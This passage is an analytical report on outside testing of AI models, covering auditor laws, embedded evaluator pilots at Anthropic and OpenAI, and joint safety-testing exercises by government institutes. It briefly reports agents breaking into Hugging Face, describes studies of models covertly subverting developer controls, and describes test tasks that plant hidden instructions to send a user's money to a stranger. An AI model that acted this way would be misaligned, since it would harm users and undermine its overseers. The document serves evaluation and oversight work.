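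The duty is binding but does not take effect until 2028. For now, the safety laws do more to make developers disclose outside testing than to make them use it. In Illinois, for example, a large developer must summarise in its transparency report how far third-party evaluators were involved in its risk assessments. A developer that used none could say so and still comply with that rule.

### California's voluntary scheme and its register of auditors

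California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on outside assessment on 9 September 2026. The first, SB 813, creates a category of "independent verification organizations" that assess AI systems and models. The office of state senator Jerry McNerney, whose bill it is, says the framework is voluntary and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state's Government Operations Agency will set requirements for the organisations' expertise and methods.

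The second bill, AB 1405, regulates auditors directly. According to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*, a law-firm summary, the agency must set up an AI Auditor Registry, and people and organisations that offer or conduct AI audits must register and meet related requirements. CIO Dive reports that the registry includes standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

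Together the laws could make it easier to tell serious testers from consultancies that only market themselves as testers, but they do little to create demand for testing. A developer with a dangerous model can decline to seek verification, and a registered auditor gains no right to examine that model. Demand could come from others, such as insurers or large customers, if they began to ask for assessments by recognised organisations.

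California's agency will set standards for assessors but cannot use SB 813 to make a developer hire one. Illinois will require developers to hire an auditor, and the same requirement specifies the auditor's qualifications. An auditor on California's register might well compete for work in Illinois, but its registration would not by itself show that it met Illinois's conditions.

### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

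In September 2026 Anthropic promised to embed outside evaluators, letting them work inside the company with access to its internal systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. Ordinary outside testers see a finished or nearly finished model, while embedded evaluators can also study how the company trained it, read records of earlier tests and ask staff to explain their decisions.

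Publication was an obstacle to agreement. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what the reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks then told Reuters that Anthropic had become more open.

METR's work at Anthropic had begun by 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR would have "employee-like access" and would publish the results of its risk assessments. According to NDTV's syndicated report *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

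Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can dispute these in public without revealing the withheld information. For example, if Anthropic removed a number that a conclusion depended on, METR could tell readers that the published evidence no longer fully supported the conclusion, and readers could then give the report less weight.

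Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; evaluators can publicly challenge redactions |
| Third | Employee-like | Similar to the second tier |

METR is in the third tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first. After publishing a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report, SecureBio is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. A cautious company may want to see how an evaluator handles secrets before granting more access, but the arrangement also lets the developer reward evaluators it likes.

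The consulting firm Accenture is a harder case because it has other business with Anthropic. Its AI business, Faculty, which had worked with the British taskforce, leads an evaluation that Anthropic pays for. The two companies have also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The same article mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic lists independence as a requirement and rules out evaluators who hold equity in the company. Accenture's technical work may be excellent, but a harsh report could damage a business relationship worth far more than the evaluation. Anthropic was also discussing evaluations with several nonprofits that would use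 their own money, which would avoid this problem.

### OpenAI's pilots

OpenAI set out its preferences before it signed any agreements. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 22 September the company published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time to fix problems before findings are published. A delay makes sense for a security hole that criminals could exploit, but it is harder to justify for a finding about poor testing practice, where it would mainly spare the company embarrassment.

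Eight days later, Apollo Research published its own conditions in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer. For instance, a developer might claim that its monitoring would catch a model that tried to disable its safeguards, and an evaluator would then look for cases that the monitoring missed. This gives both sides a definite question, though somebody still has to make sure the developer's list of claims includes the important ones.

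On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations:

- **Apollo Research** studies whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether existing safeguards would detect this.
- **METR** carries out two assessments, one of alignment (whether models behave as their developers intend) and one of monitoring. They focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward.
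- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, reviews OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- **Goodfire**, which analyses the internal workings of models, examines them during training to find and correct faults.

Goodfire works more like a technical consultant. According to ITPro, Goodfire's "primary audience" is OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of its findings.

Transluce has published the clearest account of its terms. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December 2026. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI supplies computing power, devices and desks. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and can read the models' raw chains of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer. They can request more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant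 it. Transluce will publish a record of what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

OpenAI must approve the staff whom Transluce sends. It also sees the report before release and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce otherwise has editorial control, but it cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. This could be a serious gap, because if an internal model deceived its users in a test and the released models did not, the public report would omit the deception. The unredacted findings would still go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company and also hears disputes over access.

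Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would spend four months at OpenAI. They will examine whether training gives models an incentive to subvert controls, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it occurs when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo may publicly explain the limits of its work. However, OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and it chooses which staff Apollo can interview, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

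Critics compared these terms with Altman's promise of employee-level access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reported that if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, its evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This would probably make an employee with doubts about a safety test hesitate to contact Apollo. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

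The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of partners but concluded in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge. He noted that OpenAI had linked it to the White House accord and had not mentioned the pledge. He is right that the programme falls short, at least for now, because Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

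The pilots are still a large improvement on what came before. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. They had six days on site over three visits, and so much material to review that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Apollo's team is twice as large and has four months, so its members should be able to check far more of the evidence themselves. Neither Apollo's pilot nor Transluce's, which lasts six weeks, can finish before 2027.

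### The auditor in the White House accord

The White House accord, which President Trump and technology executives signed on 29 September 2026, applies to more companies but commits them to less. Its four layers of control are the company's safeguards, the internal team that checks them, the external auditor or evaluator, and the board committee. The external assessor's task is to judge whether controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

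That wording gives the company a lot of choice. It could hire an accounting firm to confirm that staff reviewed every alert from a monitoring system, or a research group to find out whether the system misses dangerous behaviour, and either could count. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to establish standards, so they will have a large part in deciding what their own audits involve.

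The auditor reports to the board committee, and none of the four commitments requires publication. The accord is so far a voluntary pledge, though the signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies have until 31 December 2026 to hire auditors and announce a process for the internal controls that keep models from accessing digital or technical systems in unexpected ways. OpenAI and Anthropic both connect their work with outside evaluators to the accord, so they may be able to meet the deadline with agreements they already have.

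### Who selects, pays and publishes

The outside testers with the deepest access have weaker legal rights than some with less access. METR can use much of what Anthropic's own risk staff use, but no law requires Anthropic to continue the arrangement. An Illinois auditor will have a legal right to see documents, but perhaps not to test the model.

| Arrangement | Who selects the tester | Who pays | Access | Who may publish | Status in December 2026 |
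|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | The government, which runs the institute | Taxpayers | Whatever the developer agrees to | UK AISI, selectively | Voluntary; operating |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission | The Commission pays its contractors | The Commission can demand the model and source code | The Commission, within confidentiality rules | Binding; enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer | Left to the parties | Enough for the test, with two exemptions from testing | The evaluator, subject to confidentiality | Voluntary to sign; operating |
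| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | All reasonably necessary materials | A summary and redacted report must appear | Binding, but on paper until 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | The developer, if it wants an assessment | Presumably the developer | None guaranteed | Unclear | SB 813 voluntary, from January 2027; AB 1405 regulates auditors |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Nonprofits to use their own funds, under the plan discussed in October | Similar to internal risk staff, with exclusions | METR, after narrow redactions | Voluntary; under way |
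| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | More limited than METR's | More limited than METR's rights | Voluntary; early stage |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves staff | Transluce pays its staff; OpenAI covers computing | A handful of models and selected records | Transluce, after redactions; nothing on internal-only models | Voluntary; due to start in early December |
| White House accord | Each company | Presumably each company | Not specified | No duty to publish | Voluntary; auditors due by 31 December |

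## Joint exercises in which several institutes test the same model

The international network of government institutes held three joint exercises between late 2024 and mid-2025, and Singapore and South Korea held another in 2026. Only some of this work repeated a measurement, which a study of reproducibility requires. In the rest, one institute ran the test while others translated questions or graded answers.

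### The pilot on Llama 3.1

In October and November 2024, the US, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, technical experts met weekly and documented their settings. They ran the tests with two software packages, Inspect and Moonshot.

All three institutes ran two public benchmarks, GSM8K and SQuAD 2.0. GSM8K contains school mathematics word problems. SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions the text does not answer, to see whether the model makes up an answer. The network acknowledged that both were probably saturated, meaning that strong models score too close to the top for the benchmarks to distinguish between them. It used them anyway because it wanted to learn about the process of joint testing.

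| Test | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, first results (% correct) | 89.9 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 |
| GSM8K, after shared debugging | 96.2 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (F1 score) | 77.5 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

On GSM8K, every institute showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The US and Singapore used the same eight examples, but Singapore's first score was 6.5 points lower. The institutes exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to how the test software (the harness) extracted the answer from the model's reply and how many tokens (word fragments) it let the model write. With these fixed, Singapore's score rose to 96.2. The share of answers marked wrong fell from about 10 per cent to about 4 per cent, so the harness had caused more than half of the apparent errors.

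The repair shows that teams can find the cause of a gap between their scores if they share everything. It is weaker evidence that teams working separately would agree, because Singapore produced its second score after comparing code and transcripts with the other two. The institutes discussed registering their methods before future tests, which would make agreement more convincing.

On SQuAD 2.0, the institutes deliberately used different prompts. Britain gave the model basic instructions with no examples, and Singapore added four examples. The US asked for step-by-step reasoning, wrote much more prescriptive instructions and spent extra time improving them. The American F1 score, which combines precision (how much of the model's answer is right) and recall (how much of the right answer the model gave), was 9.4 points above the British one. If a government had set a threshold of 80, the model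 would have scored above it in the American test and below it in the other two.

NAAIMES later advised in its guide for outside testers that those who want to compare models should always grade answers in the same way, but may need to prompt models differently to find out the best that each can do. By that rule, the institutes should have extracted answers in the same way on GSM8K, but they could legitimately use different prompts on SQuAD as long as each reported what it had done.

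### Variation within and between institutes

Metrologists divide the variation in results like these into two parts. If one laboratory repeats a measurement, its results scatter a little around its own average. The variance of that scatter is the within-laboratory part, σ²(within). Laboratories also have different averages, and the variance of those averages is the between-laboratory part, σ²(between). A single result from a laboratory picked at random has the variance

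σ²(total) = σ²(between) + σ²(within).

The square root of the within-laboratory part measures repeatability, and the square root of the total measures reproducibility.

The three SQuAD scores have a mean of 77.8 and differ from it by −0.3, −4.5 and +4.9 points, which gives a total sample variance of 22.2 and a standard deviation of 4.7 points. If the reported ± values measure the scatter within an institute, the within-laboratory variance is the average of 0.4² and 0.3², or about 0.1. The remaining variance of about 22, more than 99 per cent of the total, is between institutes. The standard deviation between institutes is over ten times the reported ± values.

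The network does not state what the ± values mean. They are probably standard errors for the choice of questions, because the usual formula for the standard error of a percentage reproduces all four values in the table when applied to the sizes of the public test sets (1,319 questions for GSM8K and 11,873 for SQuAD 2.0). If so, they are a poor guide to the gaps between institutes, because all three used the same benchmark and an unusually hard set of questions would have lowered all three scores together. Scores could vary even less than the ± values when the same test is rerun, which would make the gaps between institutes larger by comparison.

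Three institutes are too few for a good estimate of the spread. If their scores behave like a random sample from a normal distribution, the 95 per cent interval for the standard deviation runs from about 2.5 to 30 points. Even 2.5 points is six times the larger of the two ± figures. But the institutes deliberately used different SQuAD prompts, so the standard deviation of 4.7 points reflects how much prompting can change a score and may overstate the usual disagreement between teams trying to run the same test.

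GSM8K comes closer to that case. Repairing Singapore's harness reduced the variance of the three initial scores from 11.5 to 0.8, a fall of over 90 per cent. Repeated runs by one institute would have revealed neither problem. Britain could have run its SQuAD test a hundred times and got a very precise 73.3 without learning that the US would get 82.7.

### Ten languages and a common format

In the pilot, the US alone also ran a general knowledge test in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. Since the US had given all its worked examples in English, the institutes concluded that they needed help from native speakers.

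Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, which focused mainly on language. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes how members tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages, including Cantonese and Telugu. They created 6,000 translated prompts to test the models' safeguards on privacy, crime and intellectual property, and their resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards).

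Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and a judge model graded the replies. Members then reviewed the replies and grades in the languages they knew. The judge model's grades looked fairly similar across languages, apart from outliers in areas such as privacy. The reviewers disagreed with its grades in several languages, especially those with little training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. They also found that people working in the same language could interpret the grading criteria differently, despite detailed guides.

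The published results came from one run per language. The institutes had tried several runs in English, Japanese and Chinese beforehand to check that the overall results were consistent. Australia also reran the Mandarin test, and Japan the Japanese one, to see whether the computing environment changed the results. The summary that the network released at its Paris meeting in February 2025 does not include the scores from these reruns.

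Britain ran the cybersecurity part alone, on Mistral Large. It used Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking tasks, and made ten attempts at each task in both English and Korean, 800 in all. It also ran 13,000 prompts from an internal French benchmark ten times each. Other members read the transcripts in Inspect. The network found that agreeing on prompts and software at the start saved time compared with the pilot, when the institutes had to reconcile their results afterwards.

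Institutes that share prompts and software avoid accidental gaps like the one on GSM8K, but they no longer measure how much separately built tests would differ. A fault in the shared software would also affect every score in the same way and could go unnoticed.

### Leaks and fraud in nine languages

The third exercise moved from chatbots to agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools such as email or a web browser. Nine members took part: Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. One strand dealt with fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the other with hacking. The network published its results in July 2025, and *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

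For the first strand, the institutes adapted 156 tasks from public benchmarks and a new Kenyan set, and translated them from English into eight languages. Some tasks were plainly malicious, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent passed by refusing. In others, a harmless request led the agent to a file with a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. To pass, the agent had to finish the job and ignore the instruction. A third group of tasks was harmless but easy to handle unsafely. For instance, the user might ask the agent to post draft tweets, one of which contained a password.

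Singapore ran all the tests, once for each combination of model and language. It graded the English and Hindi transcripts, and the other institutes graded those in their own languages. Dividing the grading made sense, since Singapore could hardly have judged nine languages alone. No second institute repeated the main runs, so the exercise was not a replication.

Model A, a large closed model, passed between 33 and 57 per cent of the tasks depending on the language, and averaged 46 per cent. Model B, a smaller open-weight model, passed between 14 and 35 per cent and averaged 23 per cent. Seah and colleagues found no consistent pattern in safety across languages.

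With only 156 tasks, many of the differences between languages could be due to chance. Near a pass rate of 50 per cent, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 156), or 4 percentage points. For the difference between two independent pass rates it is 4 × √2, or 5.7 points, so if the true rates were equal, the gap would be under about 11 points 95 per cent of the time. Model A passed 57.1 per cent in English and 47.4 per cent in Farsi, a gap of 9.7 points, which is within that range. A task-by-task comparison could detect a smaller gap, because the Farsi tasks are translations of the English ones and a task that is hard in one language is probably hard in the other. Model A's 33-point lead over Model B in English is far too large to be due to chance.

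Graders and translators added more uncertainty. Model A's English pass rate is 57.1 per cent in Canada's chapter and 60 per cent in the French chapter, a gap of four or five tasks. Translation also broke some tools. A name might change in the task but not in the database the agent had to search, so the agent failed for reasons unrelated to safety.

A failure like this can make a model look safer. On tasks about sensitive information, Model B's pass rate was 8 points higher in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team suspected that the model was less able to follow malicious instructions in Farsi and expected it to become less safe as its Farsi improved. The team had seen many more failed tool calls in Farsi, and agents that started a harmful task often finished it in English but only got partway in Farsi. A second institute running the same translated tasks would probably have found the same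 apparent advantage.

France and South Korea ran variations of the test. South Korea ran Model A at 11 temperature settings, five times each, and found that temperature had no significant effect on safety. It also compared models of different sizes. Larger models generally passed more often, but one large model did worse on fraud than a smaller model from the same family. The Korean team could not identify the cause but thought the judge model might have mislabelled some replies.

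### When judge models and people disagree

Two judge models also graded every transcript in the leaks and fraud strand. Singapore kept their verdicts on a separate sheet so that they would not influence the human graders. Model C, a large closed model, disagreed with the humans on 15 to 36 per cent of the transcripts, depending on the language. Model D, a smaller open-weight model whose developer claims support only for English, disagreed on 23 to 41 per cent. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports average disagreement of about 23 per cent for Model C and about 28 per cent for Model D.

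These rates are worse than they may look. The agents passed only about 35 per cent of the tasks overall, so a judge that failed every transcript without reading it would have disagreed with the humans on roughly 35 per cent. The two real judges did better than that, but Model D was only slightly better.

Some of the judges' errors were obvious. In one task, the user told the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the judges classified the request as benign. In another, a judge noted that the agent had begun a harmful task but still recorded an outright refusal. Humans and judges also disagreed about agents that started on a malicious request and then paused to ask a question. The humans marked these agents as failing because they had partly complied, while some judges passed them because they had not completed the request.

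For most languages, the judges were more lenient than the humans, but in Mandarin both judges were stricter. Testers need to know which way a judge errs as well as how often, because the direction affects the final score. Suppose humans pass 46 per cent of an agent's transcripts and a judge disagrees on 23 per cent. The judge's pass rate is also 46 per cent if the disagreements are equally common in both directions, but 69 per cent if they all come from leniency.

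The human grades were also imperfect. Graders sometimes disagreed about whether the same behaviour was harmful, and some marked unclear cases as impossible to assess while others passed or failed them. They debated, for example, whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. Some of the disagreement attributed to the judge models may therefore come from the human graders.

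France's institute noticed that the original prompt unnecessarily required the judges to decide whether a task was malicious, which the institutes already knew from how they had built it. It wrote a prompt without that question and tried it with a model on its own computers. It also recommended separate grading instructions for each kind of task, or at least for each risk scenario.

### Hacking tasks that agents solve only sometimes

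In the cybersecurity strand, UK AISI, the European Commission's AI Office and Australia each tested two open-weight models, called E and F. They used Cybench and 79 easier tasks from another public benchmark, InterCode. Both consist of "capture the flag" tasks, in which the agent has to find a hidden string, for example by breaking a code.

The three bodies agreed on a baseline: a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and access to two tools for running commands and programs. Each then changed one setting at a time. This came close to a proper reproducibility experiment, but the teams shared much of the software, including a version of Cybench that CAISI built.

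The teams analysed the results with a hierarchical statistical model, which estimates how likely the agent is to solve each task. It assumes that tasks in the same benchmark have something in common, so a lucky streak on one task changes the estimate less. The teams fitted several versions, and the best one accounted for the benchmark, the AI model, token use, tools, prompts and temperature.

The choice of benchmark had by far the largest effect. In one set of runs, Model E solved 67.5 per cent of the InterCode attempts but only 10.5 per cent of those on Cybench. Neither the prompts the teams tried nor the removal of single tools had a significant effect. Agents often worked around a missing tool, for instance by running system commands from inside a Python program. Doubling the token limit to 5 million hardly helped, because Model E mostly used the extra tokens on unproductive work.

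The statistical model contained no term for the institute, so it did not separate variation within institutes from variation between them. The small effects of prompts and tools are still encouraging, since two teams that differed only in their prompts and tools might get similar scores. But SQuAD scores in the pilot had differed by 9.4 points between prompts, so the result may hold only for these models, tasks and prompts.

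The effect of temperature is harder to interpret because Seah and colleagues report it inconsistently. In the detailed results, Model E's success fell at high temperatures while Model F's hardly changed. The key findings reverse the two models, and UK AISI repeated the reversed version in its summary. The detailed results are probably right, because the statistical model and a separate analysis of the transcripts both suggest that Model E was the one affected. The mistake matters because the network advises testers to tune such settings for each model.

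Using the same temperature did not make the two models equally random. The teams also restricted Model F to the 64 most likely options for each token, but set no such limit for Model E. They thought this might explain why temperature affected Model F less.

Repeated attempts showed that a single run would have been unreliable. Model E was inconsistent on 39 of the 79 InterCode tasks (49 per cent), solving each in some attempts but not in others, and Model F was inconsistent on 45 (57 per cent). If each of these tasks had an even chance of success, the score from a single run would have a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, and the average of ten runs would have a standard deviation of about 1.3. The actual chances vary from task to task, but the observed scatter was of a similar size, reaching 5.5 points for Model F with one of the prompts.

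Scores within one institute therefore vary much more for these agents than the ±0.3 to 0.4 seen on SQuAD. Two institutes that each ran InterCode once could easily get scores 8 points apart, even with identical software. The teams found that uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so they saw little benefit in going from five to ten attempts.

Some testers count a task as solved if the agent succeeds at least once in ten attempts, which can give a much higher score than the average success rate. An agent with a 20 per cent chance of solving a task on each attempt has an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of solving it at least once in ten. The average measures how reliable the agent is for a user, while the higher figure is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying until something works.

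The virtual machines, the simulated computers on which the agents worked, also had faults. The teams searched the InterCode transcripts for phrases such as "Service unavailable" and found signs of trouble in 13 per cent of Model E's failed attempts and 40 per cent of Model F's. On one task, both agents failed all ten times. The task required downloading a file from a website that the virtual machine could not find, although a tester easily opened the file in an ordinary browser. Another task referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", and this error directly caused four failures in ten attempts.

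Faults like these could in principle change which model looks better. In the InterCode runs where Model E solved 67.5 per cent of attempts, Model F solved about 56 per cent. If every failed attempt with signs of a fault had succeeded, Model F would have solved about 74 per cent and Model E about 72. This is an extreme case, because an agent can run into a fault but fail for another reason, and the teams judged that the tasks could still be solved in other ways. But they accepted that the faults may have lowered the scores, and suggested that testers consider leaving out tasks on which faults repeatedly cause failure.

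### Two pipelines in Singapore and South Korea

The most informative comparison since the pilot involved only the institutes of Singapore and South Korea. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026) describes how they tested whether agents leak sensitive information during ordinary work, with no attacker involved, and whether the answer depends on who builds the test environment.

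Each institute wrote six scenarios. In one from Singapore, an assistant has to schedule a meeting with another company and send a summary of the previous meeting. The notes mention that the assistant's own firm might sue the other company, which the assistant must tell only its colleagues. In one from South Korea, the agent passes a customer's request to two business partners, which are allowed to see different details.

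Both institutes ran all 12 scenarios ten times on each of three models, for 360 runs per institute. They used the same scoring criteria and the same model to judge the runs and play the human user. Each institute built its own harness and tool environment. Singapore used in-house software and allowed 60 steps, while South Korea used Inspect and allowed 150 messages. In Singapore's version the agent and the simulated user took turns, while in South Korea's the agent had to call the user as a tool.

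The variation in scores on some measures supports Baek and colleagues' conclusion that results are difficult to reproduce with separately built pipelines, but on the strictest measure the institutes agreed better than this conclusion implies. The table gives this measure, the percentage of runs in which the agent met every criterion for both correctness and safety. Singapore excluded 17 runs on the Korean scenarios because they did not finish within the limit, while South Korea had no such runs. The fourth column counts these unfinished runs as failures.

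| Scenarios from | Model | Singapore's result | Singapore's result, unfinished runs counted as failures | South Korea's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 16.7 | 16.7 | 15.0 |
| Singapore | B | 58.3 | 58.3 | 35.0 |
| Singapore | C | 23.3 | 23.3 | 26.7 |
| South Korea | A | 21.4 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| South Korea | B | 36.4 | 33.3 | 31.7 |
| South Korea | C | 19.2 | 16.7 | 18.3 |

After this adjustment, the two results in five of the six pairs are within 4 points of each other, and both institutes rank the models in the same order on each set of scenarios. With 60 runs on each side, chance alone could produce gaps of about 14 points at these pass rates, so the close agreement is partly luck.

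The exception is Model B on Singapore's scenarios, where the gap is 23 points. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance, although chance is a more likely explanation for the largest of six gaps than for a single one. Almost all of the gap comes from correctness. Model B was fully correct in 58 per cent of Singapore's runs and 35 per cent of South Korea's, while it was fully safe in 100 and 98 per cent respectively. Something in the Korean environment probably made the tasks harder for Model B, though Baek and colleagues did not identify the cause.

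The rule on unfinished runs also affects the results for correctness alone. On the Korean scenarios, Model C was fully correct in 65 per cent of Singapore's runs and 50 per cent of South Korea's. If the eight Model C runs that Singapore excluded count as failures, Singapore's figure falls to 57 per cent and the gap shrinks by more than half. Two teams running identical software could therefore publish different scores if only one of them drops unfinished runs.

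Overall agreement can also hide differences on single scenarios. On one of Singapore's onboarding scenarios, Model C was fully correct and safe in 80 per cent of South Korea's runs but in at most 40 per cent of Singapore's. Ten runs per scenario are too few to tell whether the software or chance caused the difference. A buyer who cares about that one use would learn little from the average over six scenarios.

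The safety percentages are not fully comparable, because the institutes left out criteria that did not apply. For example, an agent that never writes an email cannot leak anything in it. For Model C on the Korean scenarios, this removed 2.5 per cent of the safety criteria in Singapore's runs and 19.1 per cent in South Korea's, so the two scores cover somewhat different situations. One published score is also wrong. Baek and colleagues give Model A's safety on Singapore's scenarios as 80.0 per cent in Singapore's runs, but their counts, 242 of 284, come to 85.2 per cent, which is much closer to South Korea's 87.7.

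In the third exercise, the judge model did far better than its predecessors. People checked a tenth of the runs and agreed with it on 99.3 per cent of the individual criteria in Singapore's sample and 95.6 per cent in South Korea's. The institutes had replaced broad questions with narrow factual ones. For example, they asked whether an email disclosed an API key (a kind of password for software) rather than whether it disclosed sensitive information.

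These percentages are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, which measured agreement on whole transcripts. Each run now had many criteria, and a single disagreement could change its verdict. In Singapore's sample, humans and the judge agreed on every criterion in 91.7 per cent of runs and disagreed on at least one in the other 8.3 per cent. That is still a large improvement on the 23 to 28 per cent disagreement in 2025, though the models and tasks had also changed.

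Both institutes used the same judge, so their results may share its mistakes. In one run, an agent had to summarise software issues without revealing sensitive data, but it read only their titles. The judge gave it credit for handling the data safely. The human checker thought the criterion should not apply, because the agent had never seen the data. If the judge made the same error in both pipelines, the two safety scores would both be too high but still agree.

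The simulated user also caused errors. In the flight-booking scenario, an agent said it could not find the reservation, and the simulated user made up a confirmation number and flight times. The agent then continued with the false information. Giving the simulated user more background reduced such fabrications but did not eliminate them.

Since then, the wider network seems to have moved from joint tests to written guidance. AISI mentioned no fourth exercise in its account of the network's July 2026 meeting in Seoul. The guide members completed for that meeting does not cover agent evaluations, although NAAIMES thinks many of the practices apply to them. Members plan to focus particularly on agents in their next round of guidance.

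### What open models and public tests leave untested

The exercises relied heavily on open-weight models and public benchmarks. These suit the study of methods, because every institute can run its own copy of a model such as Llama on the same questions. But the agreements between agencies and developers exist largely for harder cases, such as an unreleased model with reduced safeguards. If a developer gives one agency access in March and another in April, it may have changed the model in between.

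The network also did not test whether institutes can reproduce each other's results on a secret benchmark. The closest case was the internal French benchmark in the second exercise. France was willing to share it with Britain, which is encouraging, but only Britain reported running it. With a classified test, the second team might not be allowed to see the first team's transcripts. Such transcripts enabled Singapore to find the fault in its GSM8K test.

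GSM8K is a public test, so Llama's training data may also have included its questions, a problem known as contamination. The agreement between the three institutes cannot rule that out.

The exercises put little pressure on the testers' independence either. The network announced in advance that it was studying methods, and it warned that the second exercise should not be used to judge whether a model was safe to release. A bad score would not have delayed any developer's launch. From the third exercise onwards, the institutes also replaced the models' names with letters. This may have made it easier to discuss faults openly, but outsiders cannot rerun a test on "Model E" without knowing which model it is.

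The institutes could run a stricter experiment with their present methods. Two of them could test the same unreleased model on held-out questions, each with its own harness and judge, and submit their scores to a third party before comparing them. They would have to fix the rules for unfinished runs in advance and repeat the test several times to separate the variation within each institute from the variation between them. With only two institutes, the estimate of variation between institutes would be very rough, but the network has ten members that could take part.

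## Published results when different evaluators score the same model

In the joint exercises, institutes whose scores differed could read each other's logs to find out why. Most evaluators publish separately, so outsiders comparing their scores can explain a gap only from what each evaluator disclosed. Gaps are easiest to explain when one organisation tested the same model twice and changed only one thing.

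### Two harnesses for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has two official scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another on the same set of games.

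In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next, in a form ARC Prize cannot read, and condenses long conversations so that the model can build on earlier work. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter harness (%) |
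|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The two headline scores are the best in each column, and they come from different effort levels. The gap is 36 points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort. Effort greatly affects scores in the Standard harness but hardly affects them with the adapter, probably because a model that keeps its reasoning does not have to work out a game's rules again. The adapter was also cheaper, costing about $17,300 at maximum effort, compared with $26,100 for the Standard harness.

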